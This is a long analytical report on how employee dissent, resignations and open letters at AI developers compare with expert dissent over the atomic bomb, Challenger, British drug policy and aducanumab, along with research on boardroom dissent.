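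The best-known success in the technology industry came in 2018. Google had agreed to help the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Staff wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 3,000 people had signed by early April, and about 4,000 had signed later. About a dozen employees resigned.

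Google defended the work, saying its software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. The contract was small, though leaked emails suggested it might eventually bring in $250 million a year. On June 1, Google's head of cloud computing told staff the company wouldn't renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later, Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons but allowed other military work.

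The contract ended, though without the immediate cancellation the signatories had asked for, and Google's new policy was weaker than they wanted. That policy lasted until February 2025, when Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles. The Pentagon had continued Maven with other companies, so the outcome satisfied people who wanted Google out of the project but not those who wanted to stop the military from using the technology.

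Another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. Employees of several competing developers signed it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) counts over 1,100 signatories, and Nolan later reported more than 1,300. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

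The signatories argued that society might need the option of taking more time to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight, but that competition made it very hard for a company to slow down alone. *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, a Greek report from insider.gr, lists Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan, Pachocki of OpenAI, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signatories.

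An employee takes little risk by signing a letter that the chief executive has also signed, so signing *Pacing the Frontier* is weaker evidence of courage than joining the Maven protest was. It's also debatable whether the letter counts as dissent. The Maven staff wanted their own managers to reverse a decision, while *Pacing the Frontier* asked a government to act and didn't require any company to change its plans immediately. It called for the option to slow down rather than an actual slowdown, so people who disagreed about whether to pause could all sign it.

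The broad wording had an advantage, however. Researchers at rival companies could see that hundreds of their counterparts shared their worry, which matters if each company's excuse for racing is that the others won't stop. An OpenAI employee who later proposed a delay could point out that the company's chief scientist had endorsed the idea.

Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that by October the US government had brushed aside calls for global AI governance. Executives who sign an open letter calling for it can therefore blame Washington if nothing happens. Staff could have made this harder by also asking their employers for something a company can do alone, such as saying in advance which test result would make it stop training.

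### An appeal to two attorneys general

OpenAI's critics had more success in 2025, when they wrote to officials who already had power over the company. In December 2024 OpenAI had announced that its business would become a public benefit corporation and run its own operations, while the nonprofit would hold shares and fund charitable work in areas such as health and education. OpenAI needed a great deal of money, and its investors wanted a simpler structure. But the plan would have taken away the nonprofit's control of the technology it existed to oversee.

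In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, lawyers, AI experts and nonprofit leaders published an open letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. These officials supervise charities, so they could hold OpenAI to its stated purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The signatories asked them to demand that OpenAI explain how its restructuring plan would serve that purpose, and to stop the restructuring so that the nonprofit kept control.

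The signatories relied heavily on OpenAI's own words. In 2023 Altman had told Congress that the company's unusual structure kept it focused on its mission, and had listed safeguards such as nonprofit control and a cap on investors' profits. The signatories asked why safeguards that mattered in 2023 had become obstacles by 2024. They didn't need confidential documents to ask this, and some had left OpenAI years before. Page Hedley, one of the organisers, had worked there in 2017 and 2018.

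On May 5, about two weeks after the letter appeared, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control. The company attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. This is unusually good evidence that outside pressure mattered, because the company named the officials the critics had appealed to. But it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the letter rather than from other campaigns, such as the EyesOnOpenAI coalition's, or from Elon Musk's lawsuit.

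The restructuring went ahead on October 28, 2025, with 20 concessions to the attorneys general. The table follows the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| Safeguard | OpenAI's plan, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| The nonprofit controls the business | No | It approves safety and security decisions, and appoints and can dismiss the company's directors |
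| Attorneys general can oversee control of the business | No | Yes, through the nonprofit and the 20 concessions |
| Most directors are independent | No requirement | Yes, but the company's board judges who counts as independent |
| The nonprofit governs AGI | No | No |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI, and help it | Not by default | Yes, but not in the company's certificate of incorporation |
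| Profits above a cap go to the nonprofit | No | No; it got a 26% stake and a right to more shares |

The second request therefore partly succeeded. The attorneys general didn't stop the restructuring, but they secured a power to halt model releases, a power that OpenAI's original plan would have removed. Not For Private Gain calls the outcome a substantial improvement but still says the restructuring goes against the mission.

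The first request was less successful. OpenAI must now report publicly every year on its progress towards its mission. But when the group assessed the deal in November 2025, OpenAI still hadn't published the document that defines the safety committee's powers, or said how many extra shares the nonprofit could receive. The nonprofit gets those shares only if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaigners worry that this gives the nonprofit a financial reason to prefer speed, even when its safety committee is deciding whether to hold back a model.

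The campaigners lost mostly on money and ownership. OpenAI could give the nonprofit a say over safety without frightening investors, but its shares would have been harder to sell if its most valuable technology might one day belong to a charity. The campaigners accept that nonprofit control of AGI may not be compatible with a stock market listing.

The letter worked better than most of the resignations because it went to officials with binding authority and a legal duty to use it. It also reached them before the decision was final, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general not to object. Employees elsewhere can't simply copy this. Anthropic, for example, isn't controlled by a charity, so its staff would have to find an official with a different kind of power over it. But before writing to the public, employees elsewhere should still ask whether anyone can legally stop the decision and when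 that power runs out.

### Whether anyone can test the warnings

A warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030 is hard to disprove before then, and survival wouldn't show whether the warning was right. If Hubinger's estimate is correct, we have an almost nine in ten chance of surviving the decade. The Next Web points out that subjective probabilities of unprecedented events aren't measurements, and that some serious researchers put the risk at effectively zero.

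Insiders have also been wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. People who work closely with a fast-improving technology may know more than outsiders about the next model but be no better at predicting the next decade.

Surveys show that the worry isn't confined to a few resigning employees. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10 percent when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. These are opinions, many from people who had never worked on frontier models, so they can't settle whether the worry is justified.

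A warning usually contains several claims, and some are easier to test than the prediction at the end. Coxon said that people inside the companies privately feared extinction, and senior colleagues confirmed this within a day. One anonymous staff survey could test Marks's claim that concern rises with seniority. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. By September 2027, researchers should be able to judge from tests on sealed networks whether he was roughly right.

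Dwyer's answer in New York suggests another way to deal with the problem. If a developer must make an extremely strong case that it can control a model before training it, the critic no longer has to prove that disaster is likely. The company has to show its evidence, and the critic can look for flaws in it. This places a heavy burden on companies, which may delay models that would have been safe. That burden is reasonable if the possible harm is extinction, but less so if it is bad financial advice from a chatbot.

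A resignation statement will persuade more sceptics if it includes a claim that a stranger could check within a year. For example, "My team never received the computing power it was promised" will persuade more of them than "the company isn't taking this seriously", even if the second matters more to the writer.

### Whether resignations leave the less cautious in charge

Amodei told CNN that if his company, Anthropic, goes too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology". A worried researcher could likewise reason that resigning would give the job to someone who worries less. Coxon rejected this reasoning because, if everyone accepts it, nobody ever stops.

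How much a resignation weakens safety depends on the person's job. Coxon trained models, so his departure removed a worker from the race he objected to. Leike, Sharma and Robinson worked on making models safer, and their employers lost experience that a new hire couldn't immediately replace, though Leike continued his research elsewhere. A safety specialist therefore needs a better reason to leave than a pretraining researcher does, and should first ask who would take over.

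The danger is greater if cautious people leave one after another, as Hirschman predicted they would when exit is easy. Robinson wrote of joining "a parade of former colleagues". But it isn't clear that only complacent people remain. If Marks is right that the most senior people at Anthropic are the most concerned, it still has worried staff, and the more serious question is why their worry hasn't slowed the company down more.

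Staying is also risky, because managers may learn that they can ignore someone who will never leave. Safety staff can reduce this risk by deciding privately, well in advance, what would make them resign, and telling a colleague so that it's harder to change their criteria later. If they leave, they can brief a director before their access ends and hand over their unresolved objections to someone who is staying.

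Coxon and Hubinger reached opposite decisions about whether to work at Anthropic, and each made the other more effective. Coxon could speak bluntly because he had nothing left to lose there, while Hubinger, who still had access, could confirm that the fear was real. They don't seem to have coordinated, but other dissenters could. Before resigning, a researcher could ask colleagues which parts of a resignation statement they would publicly support, and leave out anything that would force them to choose between defending the company and defending a friend.

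## Expert dissent in nuclear weapons, spaceflight, drug policy and medicines

Most resignations and open letters at AI developers are too recent for anyone to judge their warnings. Older fields have disputes that ended long ago and are documented in testimony, minutes and once-secret files. Experts objected to the use of the atomic bomb, the launch of a space shuttle, British drug policy and the approval of an Alzheimer's drug. They lost all four arguments at the time, though some later got much of what they wanted.

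### The atomic bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, because he feared Hitler would get one first. *Rotblat Account* describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing some forty years later and didn't claim to remember the exact words. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had given up its bomb project, and Rotblat asked to go home to Britain.

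The intelligence chief at Los Alamos, where Rotblat worked, had a thick dossier on him. Agents had accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Much of this was easy to disprove, and the chief conceded that the dossier was worthless, but he still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed that Rotblat would say he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed on Christmas Eve.

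Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the project, as one would expect when someone leaves without voicing his objections. He found that colleagues with similar doubts stayed because they were curious about the science, thought the bomb might save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He wasn't free to argue with any of them. He was a far more effective dissenter later, when he could say what he thought. He helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from East and West discussed nuclear weapons, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them.

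Scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory tried to argue from inside the project. *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, traces their effort to June 2, 1945, when the physicist Arthur Compton briefed them on a government committee's findings about the bomb. Nine days later, in *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) urged the government to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of other nations, in a desert or on a barren island, before deciding whether to use it on Japan.

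The Franck Report argued that secrecy would not protect America's lead for long, because other countries already knew the basic physics and might catch up in three or four years. It held that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that few countries would trust a nation that had secretly built such a weapon and dropped it without warning. Even if an agreement seemed unlikely, the report favored waiting, because revealing the bomb would start the race and America would do better to build up its stockpile first. Part of this forecast held up well, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

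A military censor inked out one sentence of the report and rewrote another, in which the scientists had said military tacticians alone shouldn't make the decision. A panel of four physicists, including Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, then rejected the proposed demonstration and wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." They could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and people were dying every day that it continued. Franck and his colleagues understood the bomb but had no special knowledge of Japanese politics, and they admitted they couldn't speak with authority on international policy.

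Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, tried to reach President Truman directly. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, had already refused to pass on a memo from him, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). In an early version of his petition, *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, Szilard asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. That version drew 59 signatures in Chicago, and Szilard softened it to attract more. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), he and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bombs unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. They dated it July 17, the day after the first test of the bomb.

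Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels, which led to him. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Kenneth Nichols, an army engineer, who passed it to Groves. Groves kept it until August. An assistant to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, then filed it as secret, and it never reached Stimson or Truman.

Secrecy also kept the number of signatures down, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History points out. Groves told workers only what they needed for their own tasks, so many didn't know they were building a bomb. At Oak Ridge, another project site, the petition spread quickly until the military stopped it, on the grounds that it implied the project had a usable weapon. The security concern was reasonable in wartime, but the ban left the signers with no permitted way to gather support.

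It is unclear whether Truman would have acted differently if he had read the petition. On July 26 the Allies published surrender terms that promised Japanese soldiers "peaceful and productive lives", and Japan's government did not accept them. Truman could have decided that this roughly met Szilard's conditions, though the terms didn't mention the atomic bomb or the emperor's future. Szilard had won signatures by softening his demand, but the softer demand was close to what the government was about to do anyway. The demonstration that Franck and colleagues wanted would have been a much bigger change.

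Few of the signers worked on weapons again. Some couldn't get security clearance, and others didn't want the work. Gene Dannen, who put the petition online, found government lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. He infers that officials used the lists to retaliate, which is plausible but unproved. Groves looked for evidence that Szilard had broken secrecy laws but didn't find enough.

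After the war, scientists from the project were free to address the public and Congress. Many lobbied against a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress put a civilian commission in charge instead. The scientists had no influence on the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they helped decide who controlled the technology afterwards.

### The launch of Challenger

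On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chair, William Rogers, found that hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket after its rubber O-ring seals failed.

Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, had worried about these seals for months. In a memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, he warned managers that without immediate action they stood "in jeopardy of losing a flight". On the afternoon before the launch, he and his colleagues learned that the temperature at the launch site would fall to around 20°F overnight.

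When a booster ignites, the O-ring has a fraction of a second to move into place and seal the joint. Boisjoly argued that cold rubber is harder and moves more slowly, like "trying to shove a brick into a crack versus a sponge", as he told the commission. If the main seal was late, the backup might not work either. The coldest launch so far, in January 1985, had left the most soot behind the main seal, with the O-rings at about 53°F.

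NASA's managers quickly found a weakness in Boisjoly's evidence. A launch at 75°F had also left soot behind a seal. Boisjoly replied that the warm launch had left much less soot, but he couldn't quantify the danger when they asked him to. He had been trying to get better data on cold rubber since October.

In a telephone conference that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F. George Hardy of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, said he was "appalled" but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one. He said such a rule might ground the shuttle until April.

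NASA would have delayed the launch at this point if Thiokol had repeated its advice. Instead, Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went through their sketches and photographs again, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend the launch.

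Lund's explanation to the commission is probably the most useful part of the testimony for later dissenters. Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could prove that the seals would fail when most of the earlier ones hadn't.

When the conference resumed, Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, asked whether anyone disagreed with Thiokol's new recommendation, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly believed that he had done all he could and that managers had the right to decide after hearing an engineer. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at the launch site, kept arguing with NASA's managers after the call and told them he wouldn't want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry.

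The people who could stop the launch never heard any of this. Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, had suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, the head of the shuttle programme, but Reinartz decided against it. Around 11:30 that night Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich about the ships that were to recover the boosters from the sea, but apparently didn't mention the seals. Mulloy later testified that his level of management had resolved the matter and that no rule required him to report it. Rogers asked Aldrich and three other senior officials whether they had known of Thiokol's objections, and all four said no. The launch director, Gene Thomas, added that he wouldn't have launched if he had known.

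The commission that investigated the Challenger disaster thought it highly unlikely that fully informed officials would have gone ahead with the launch. It criticised NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center for trying to solve serious problems internally, and found that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers "to accommodate a major customer". Marshall had also formally restricted launches because of seal damage, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row without telling top officials.

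NASA grounded the shuttles for more than two and a half years and redesigned the joint. Thiokol demoted McDonald after he told the commission about the argument, but members of Congress protested, and he went on to lead the redesign. Without an outside inquiry, Thiokol's written recommendation to launch might have been the main record of that evening.

### Written procedures for dissent at NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

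In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and seven more astronauts. Engineers had asked for pictures of its damaged wing while it was in orbit, and managers had refused. The accident board recommended an independent engineering authority, and NASA responded by creating technical authorities, according to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*. These are engineering, safety and health officials whom NASA appoints and funds separately from the projects they oversee, so a project manager can't cut their budget for objecting.

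They are also responsible for the agency's formal dissent procedure. Under NASA's governance policy (2023), staff who disagree with a decision can either support it fully anyway or request a formal dissent. The two sides then write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and present them together to the next level of management. A dissenter who loses can appeal as far up as the head of the agency. Anyone who rejects the dissent while an appeal is pending must explain why to the dissenter and to the managers above.

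If these rules had applied before the Challenger launch, and NASA had allowed a contractor's engineer to use them, Boisjoly could have insisted on a joint statement to Aldrich, and Mulloy couldn't have kept the argument at his own level. The policy has no fixed deadlines, but the director of a NASA centre can ask for a fast hearing, which is essential when the launch is the next morning. NASA also requires the people whose lives are at risk to agree formally to take that risk, which Challenger's crew couldn't have done for the O-rings because nobody told them about the problem.

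A dissent procedure doesn't guarantee that managers will welcome its use. In 2024, faults in Boeing's Starliner spacecraft left two astronauts on the space station for about nine months. An official investigation found that leaders at NASA and Boeing had conveyed "a posture of risk acceptance" that divided the team (quoted in Roberto 2026). NASA's chief, Jared Isaacman, said that decision-making and leadership were more troubling than the hardware, according to Scientific American. But on the most important question, NASA eventually took the more cautious option and brought the spacecraft home empty.

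The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has a slower and more detailed system. Staff who disagree with a draft can record that they don't concur. Once the agency has adopted a position, they can file a differing professional opinion, which must set out that position, their own view, what might happen if the agency ignores it, and an alternative. The version of the rules that the NRC (2023) approved in July 2023 sets these target times for the main steps.

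| Step | What happens | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | A programme manager checks that the objection qualifies | 10 business days |
| Quick settlement | The two sides may try to agree informally | 10 business days |
| Panel | Usually three experts, one of them from the dissenter's own list if possible | 10 business days to appoint, 75 to report |
| Decision | A senior manager answers with reasons | 135 business days from filing |
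| Appeal | The agency's top manager, or the commissioners, reconsider | 77 more business days |

People who helped write the disputed position or have authority over the dissenter shouldn't sit on the panel, and panel members are supposed to ignore the dissenter's motives. The manager who makes the decision doesn't have to follow the panel's report. Contractors can file an objection but can't appeal, and an employee who doesn't want to be named can ask a manager to file it for them.

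A dissenter who uses every step can wait about ten months for a final answer. That delay is tolerable for a reactor that will run for decades, and the rules let senior officials act sooner if the danger is immediate. But many people who know the system think it should be improved. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) describes a workshop of former commissioners, leaders and staff that devoted part of a session to improving it. POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a watchdog group's review of dissent channels across US agencies, found few public success stories. Some successes may never become public, since a manager who expects a formal objection may fix the problem before it is filed.

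### David Nutt and Britain's drug laws

British ministers must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before they change a drug's legal class, which affects the penalties for possession and supply. Company advisory councils usually lack this right to be consulted. But ministers don't have to follow the drugs council's advice. In 2008 it advised keeping cannabis in Class C, the lowest class, and ministers moved it up to Class B. In February 2009 it recommended moving ecstasy down from Class A to Class B, and they refused.

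David Nutt, a psychiatrist who studied how drugs affect the brain, chaired the council by then. He had just published an article suggesting that horse riding caused serious harm more often than ecstasy did. The Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, told him off, and he apologised. That July he gave a lecture arguing that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, ecstasy or LSD, and that the government had misused evidence when it reclassified cannabis. A research centre published the lecture at the end of October.

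Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed Nutt within days, writing that he couldn't be "both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy". This objection has some merit, because the public may assume that a council's chair is speaking for the council, and ministers can legitimately consider things besides measured harm, such as how teenagers might interpret a drug's move to a lower class. But Nutt had given an academic lecture on his own subject, about decisions the government had already made. If a scientific adviser can't do that, people will reasonably wonder whether advisers are leaving out other things too.

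Two members of the council resigned over the weekend, and three more followed on November 10 after a meeting with Johnson. Other scientists quickly drafted principles for the treatment of independent advice and asked the government to adopt them. The principles gave ministers a specific proposal to agree to while they needed scientists to keep serving on dozens of other committees.

The government published its own version of the principles in March 2010. Under these, advisers may publish their research and speak to the press, even when their advice conflicts with policy, but should make clear in what capacity they are speaking. Ministers should explain publicly why they reject scientific advice. The government also included a clause that neither side should "act to undermine mutual trust", which critics feared a minister could use against the next outspoken chair. The following government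 referred to the principles in its code of conduct for ministers.

The dissenters won a rule about advice but lost the argument over drug classification, with cannabis staying in Class B and ecstasy in Class A. In 2011 Parliament also removed a requirement that the council include members from particular professions, such as medicine and pharmacy, which gave ministers more freedom in choosing members. Nutt and several of his former colleagues founded an independent committee on drugs, where they could publish whatever they liked, but ministers no longer had to consult them.

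### The approval of aducanumab

Biogen's drug aducanumab removes clumps of a protein called amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of the drug because an early analysis predicted that both would fail. It later examined more data and found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, but that the drug hadn't helped in the other trial, which had the same design. Around 40% of patients on the high dose had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, though many had no symptoms.

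In November 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked an advisory committee whether the positive trial, considered alone, provided strong evidence that the drug worked. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain. The FDA then asked whether it could reasonably treat that trial as the main evidence of effectiveness, given everything else that was known. Nobody voted yes, ten voted no and one was uncertain. The FDA's own statistician had also advised against relying on the trial.

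In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway. It used accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug has an effect that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. Here the effect was the removal of amyloid. The FDA required Biogen to run another trial to confirm the benefit, with a deadline years away.

The FDA could fairly say that it hadn't contradicted the committee, whose votes concerned a different standard. Patients with a fatal disease had few other options, and many of their families wanted the chance to try the drug. But the committee's members had good reason to object, because an FDA official had told them at the November meeting that the agency wasn't treating amyloid as a substitute for proof of benefit. The agency then approved the drug on a ground it had never asked them to judge.

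Three members resigned within days. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who studies drug regulation, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". The other two were neurologists, Joel Perlmutter and David Knopman. Knopman had not voted because he had worked on one of the trials. Other doctors could easily check their objections because the FDA had published the data and the committee's votes.

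In July the FDA narrowed the label from everyone with Alzheimer's to people at an early stage of the disease, like those in the trials. Some large hospitals declined to give the drug. Biogen halved its price of $56,000 a year in December, but it still sold very little. The biggest setback came in April 2022, when Medicare, the government insurance programme that covers most older Americans, decided to pay for the drug only for patients in approved clinical trials. Biogen abandoned aducanumab in January 2024.

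The resignations drew attention to the weak evidence, but Medicare had its own reasons to act. It faced a potentially enormous bill, and it could legally consider whether a treatment was "reasonable and necessary", whatever the FDA had decided. Two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, later slowed the disease modestly in large trials, so the FDA's theory about amyloid may have been partly right, although the committee was right that Biogen's trials didn't show it.

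### Why the outcomes differed

| | Timing | Evidence | Allies | Demand | Outside body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Weeks before use | Sound physics, uncertain politics | Many in Chicago, few with power | A demonstration, then a public warning | None with access until the war ended |
| Challenger | The night before | A plausible trend with few data points | Engineers, until their vice president changed his mind | No launch below 53°F | A commission, after the deaths |
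| British drug policy | Mostly after the decisions | Published research on harms | Council members and leading scientists | At first lower drug classes, then rules on advice | Parliament and the press |
| Aducanumab | Seven months before approval | Trial results anyone could read | The FDA's statistician, many doctors | Better proof before approval | Medicare |

Objecting early mattered less than having someone else who could act after the decision-maker had said no. The aducanumab committee voted against the drug seven months before the FDA's decision and still lost, while the Challenger engineers came within half an hour of stopping the launch the evening before. Medicare didn't need the FDA's permission to refuse to pay for aducanumab. Szilard had nobody with that kind of power to turn to, because Congress as a whole didn't know about the bomb and he could have gone to prison for telling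 the newspapers.

The aducanumab committee also benefited from having evidence that outsiders could check, since any hospital doctor could read the same trial results and reach the same conclusion. Boisjoly was right about the cold, but his case depended partly on his memory of how black the soot had been, and he had to make it by telephone to people who hadn't examined the parts.

A specific demand can have a weakness too. Thiokol chose 53°F because that was the coldest temperature it had experience with, so Mulloy could attack it as a new rule with little data behind it. McDonald thought the engineers could have defended 40°F instead, because he understood that the motor was supposed to work between 40°F and 90°F. He told the commission that he could see why NASA disputed 53°F but not why it would accept a launch below 40°F. The forecast was far below both. If the engineers had relied on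 the existing limit, NASA would have had to explain why it was breaking its own specification.

How much allies helped depended on what they could withhold. Nutt's colleagues could threaten a system that relied on unpaid scientists, and they got new rules within five months. The 69 people who signed with Szilard had little bargaining power once the bomb existed, because the government could use it without most of them.

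### Where the comparison with AI companies breaks down

All four decisions belonged to governments, though private companies made the boosters and the drug. That gave dissenters advantages that people at a private AI company don't have. The FDA normally discusses new drugs with its advisers in public, and a presidential commission could make NASA's managers explain themselves on television. An AI company can keep an adviser's vote secret and never explain why it ignored the vote. AI also has no equivalent of Medicare, a buyer so large that its refusal to pay for a product can make the product fail. Big customers could demand evidence before they bought a model, but they would have to act separately, and their rivals might accept less evidence.

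AI developers also work much faster, and the NRC's procedure could outlast several of their models. A company that copied it would need to finish the process in days, or hold the model back until it had answered the dissent. NASA's approach of sending a joint statement quickly up the hierarchy would be easier to adopt.

The harm may also be harder to recognise. Investigators recovered pieces of Challenger's booster and identified the joint that had failed. If a chatbot makes some of its users more isolated, there may be no single event to investigate, and the company may hold most of the data. At the other extreme, a disaster of the kind some AI researchers fear might leave nobody able to hold an inquiry.

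In other ways AI staff are better off than their predecessors. Rotblat needed permission to leave and couldn't give his reasons, while an AI researcher can resign, criticise the company and join a competitor within two weeks. But competition also lets managers reply that a delay will only help someone less careful. The Manhattan Project began with a similar argument about Germany, which was a more frightening rival than any AI company. When Germany dropped out of the race, Rotblat left, but nearly everyone else kept working.

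## Private or public: what studies find and how to choose

Famous disputes can show why one objection worked but not what usually happens, because few people write about objections raised in quiet meetings. Researchers have looked for patterns in laboratory experiments, boardroom votes, resignation notices and company hotlines. None of the studies below is about AI developers, and some findings carry over much better than others.

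### Sincere dissent and devil's advocates

A company that wants criticism without conflict can ask someone to play devil's advocate, arguing against a plan whether or not they believe the argument. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether this works as well as real disagreement.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Each participant considered how much compensation someone should get and read arguments that the researchers had written but attributed to three other people. Two of them agreed with the participant that the amount should be low. The third, person B, either agreed too or argued for a high amount. Some participants thought B was sincere, while others were told that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both cases.

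Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mainly led them to find more support for the view they already held, while the sincere dissenter led them to think more widely.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared the number and quality of solutions people produced when they faced a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one who agreed with the assigned argument, and one who didn't. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. So the role itself seems to weaken an argument, even when the person playing it believes what they say.

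Nemeth said in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She added that a single challenger, even one who is wrong, can free others from the pressure of a unanimous majority.

The pre-mortems in OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases are close to assigned dissent. They may still produce good ideas, but Nemeth's results suggest giving the job to someone who actually thinks the project could fail. The results also suggest that a worried researcher shouldn't begin with "just to play devil's advocate". The phrase feels safer, but it gives colleagues a reason not to take the objection seriously.

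The participants in these experiments had no salary or promotion to lose, and nobody measured whether an organisation changed its decision. Managers could think harder after a sincere objection and still launch the model.

### What happens when directors vote no

China offers much better evidence about real decisions, because in 2004 its securities regulator began requiring listed companies to disclose how independent directors voted, including dissenters' names and opinions. Jiang, Wan and Zhao, in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one independent director had abstained or voted no. Such votes occurred in only about 0.6% of board meetings, and usually only one director dissented.

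The boards passed 92% of these proposals anyway, which is unsurprising because independent directors were usually in the minority and managers or large shareholders set the agenda. But outsiders reacted strongly. In the week of the dissent, news coverage of the company rose to more than four times its normal level. Share prices fell by about 2 to 2.6% relative to the market, and by 3 to 3.5% at companies with few institutional investors, whose shareholders had fewer other sources of information. New bank lending fell over the following year, and the regulator almost always investigated.

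Companies reappointed 44.6% of the dissenters, compared with 55.6% of their colleagues. Directors in their first term, who could still hope for a second, were less likely to dissent than second-term directors voting on the same proposal. But dissenters later won more seats on other companies' boards, and regulators were less likely to punish them if the company was found to have broken the rules. Lawyers dissented most and the heads of other companies least. Directors with social ties to the boss, such as a shared university or home town, also dissented less.

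Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted on the same proposal, so they could rule out that dissenters simply sat on the boards of worse companies. But they couldn't see proposals that managers had dropped after a director spoke to them privately. The 92% figure therefore measures how often open dissent failed to stop a proposal that had already reached a vote, not how often private dissent works.

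The finding about outsiders is the most useful one for AI developers, though it depends on the dissent being published. American companies don't have to publish directors' votes, so a recorded dissent at OpenAI or Anthropic may help a later court or board without alerting outsiders now. Investors may also react differently than they did in China, where many of the disputes concerned acquisitions or deals with insiders in which shareholders could be cheated. An AI safety dissenter often wants a delay that would cost shareholders money, so the share price might rise when the dissenter loses. Regulators and large customers would probably be more sympathetic.

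Later work on China suggests what makes directors speak up. Ma and Khanna, in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found that directors were more likely to dissent in the 60 days before the chair who appointed them left, or after that chair had gone. Yuan and Zou, in *Governance by One-Lot Shares*, found that after a quasi-official investor bought a small number of shares in some companies, independent directors there cast more dissenting votes and insiders diverted fewer company assets. Directors whom this investor questioned went on to lose board seats. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could try something similar at OpenAI by asking individual members of the SSC what they thought of a release, instead of accepting a single answer from the company.

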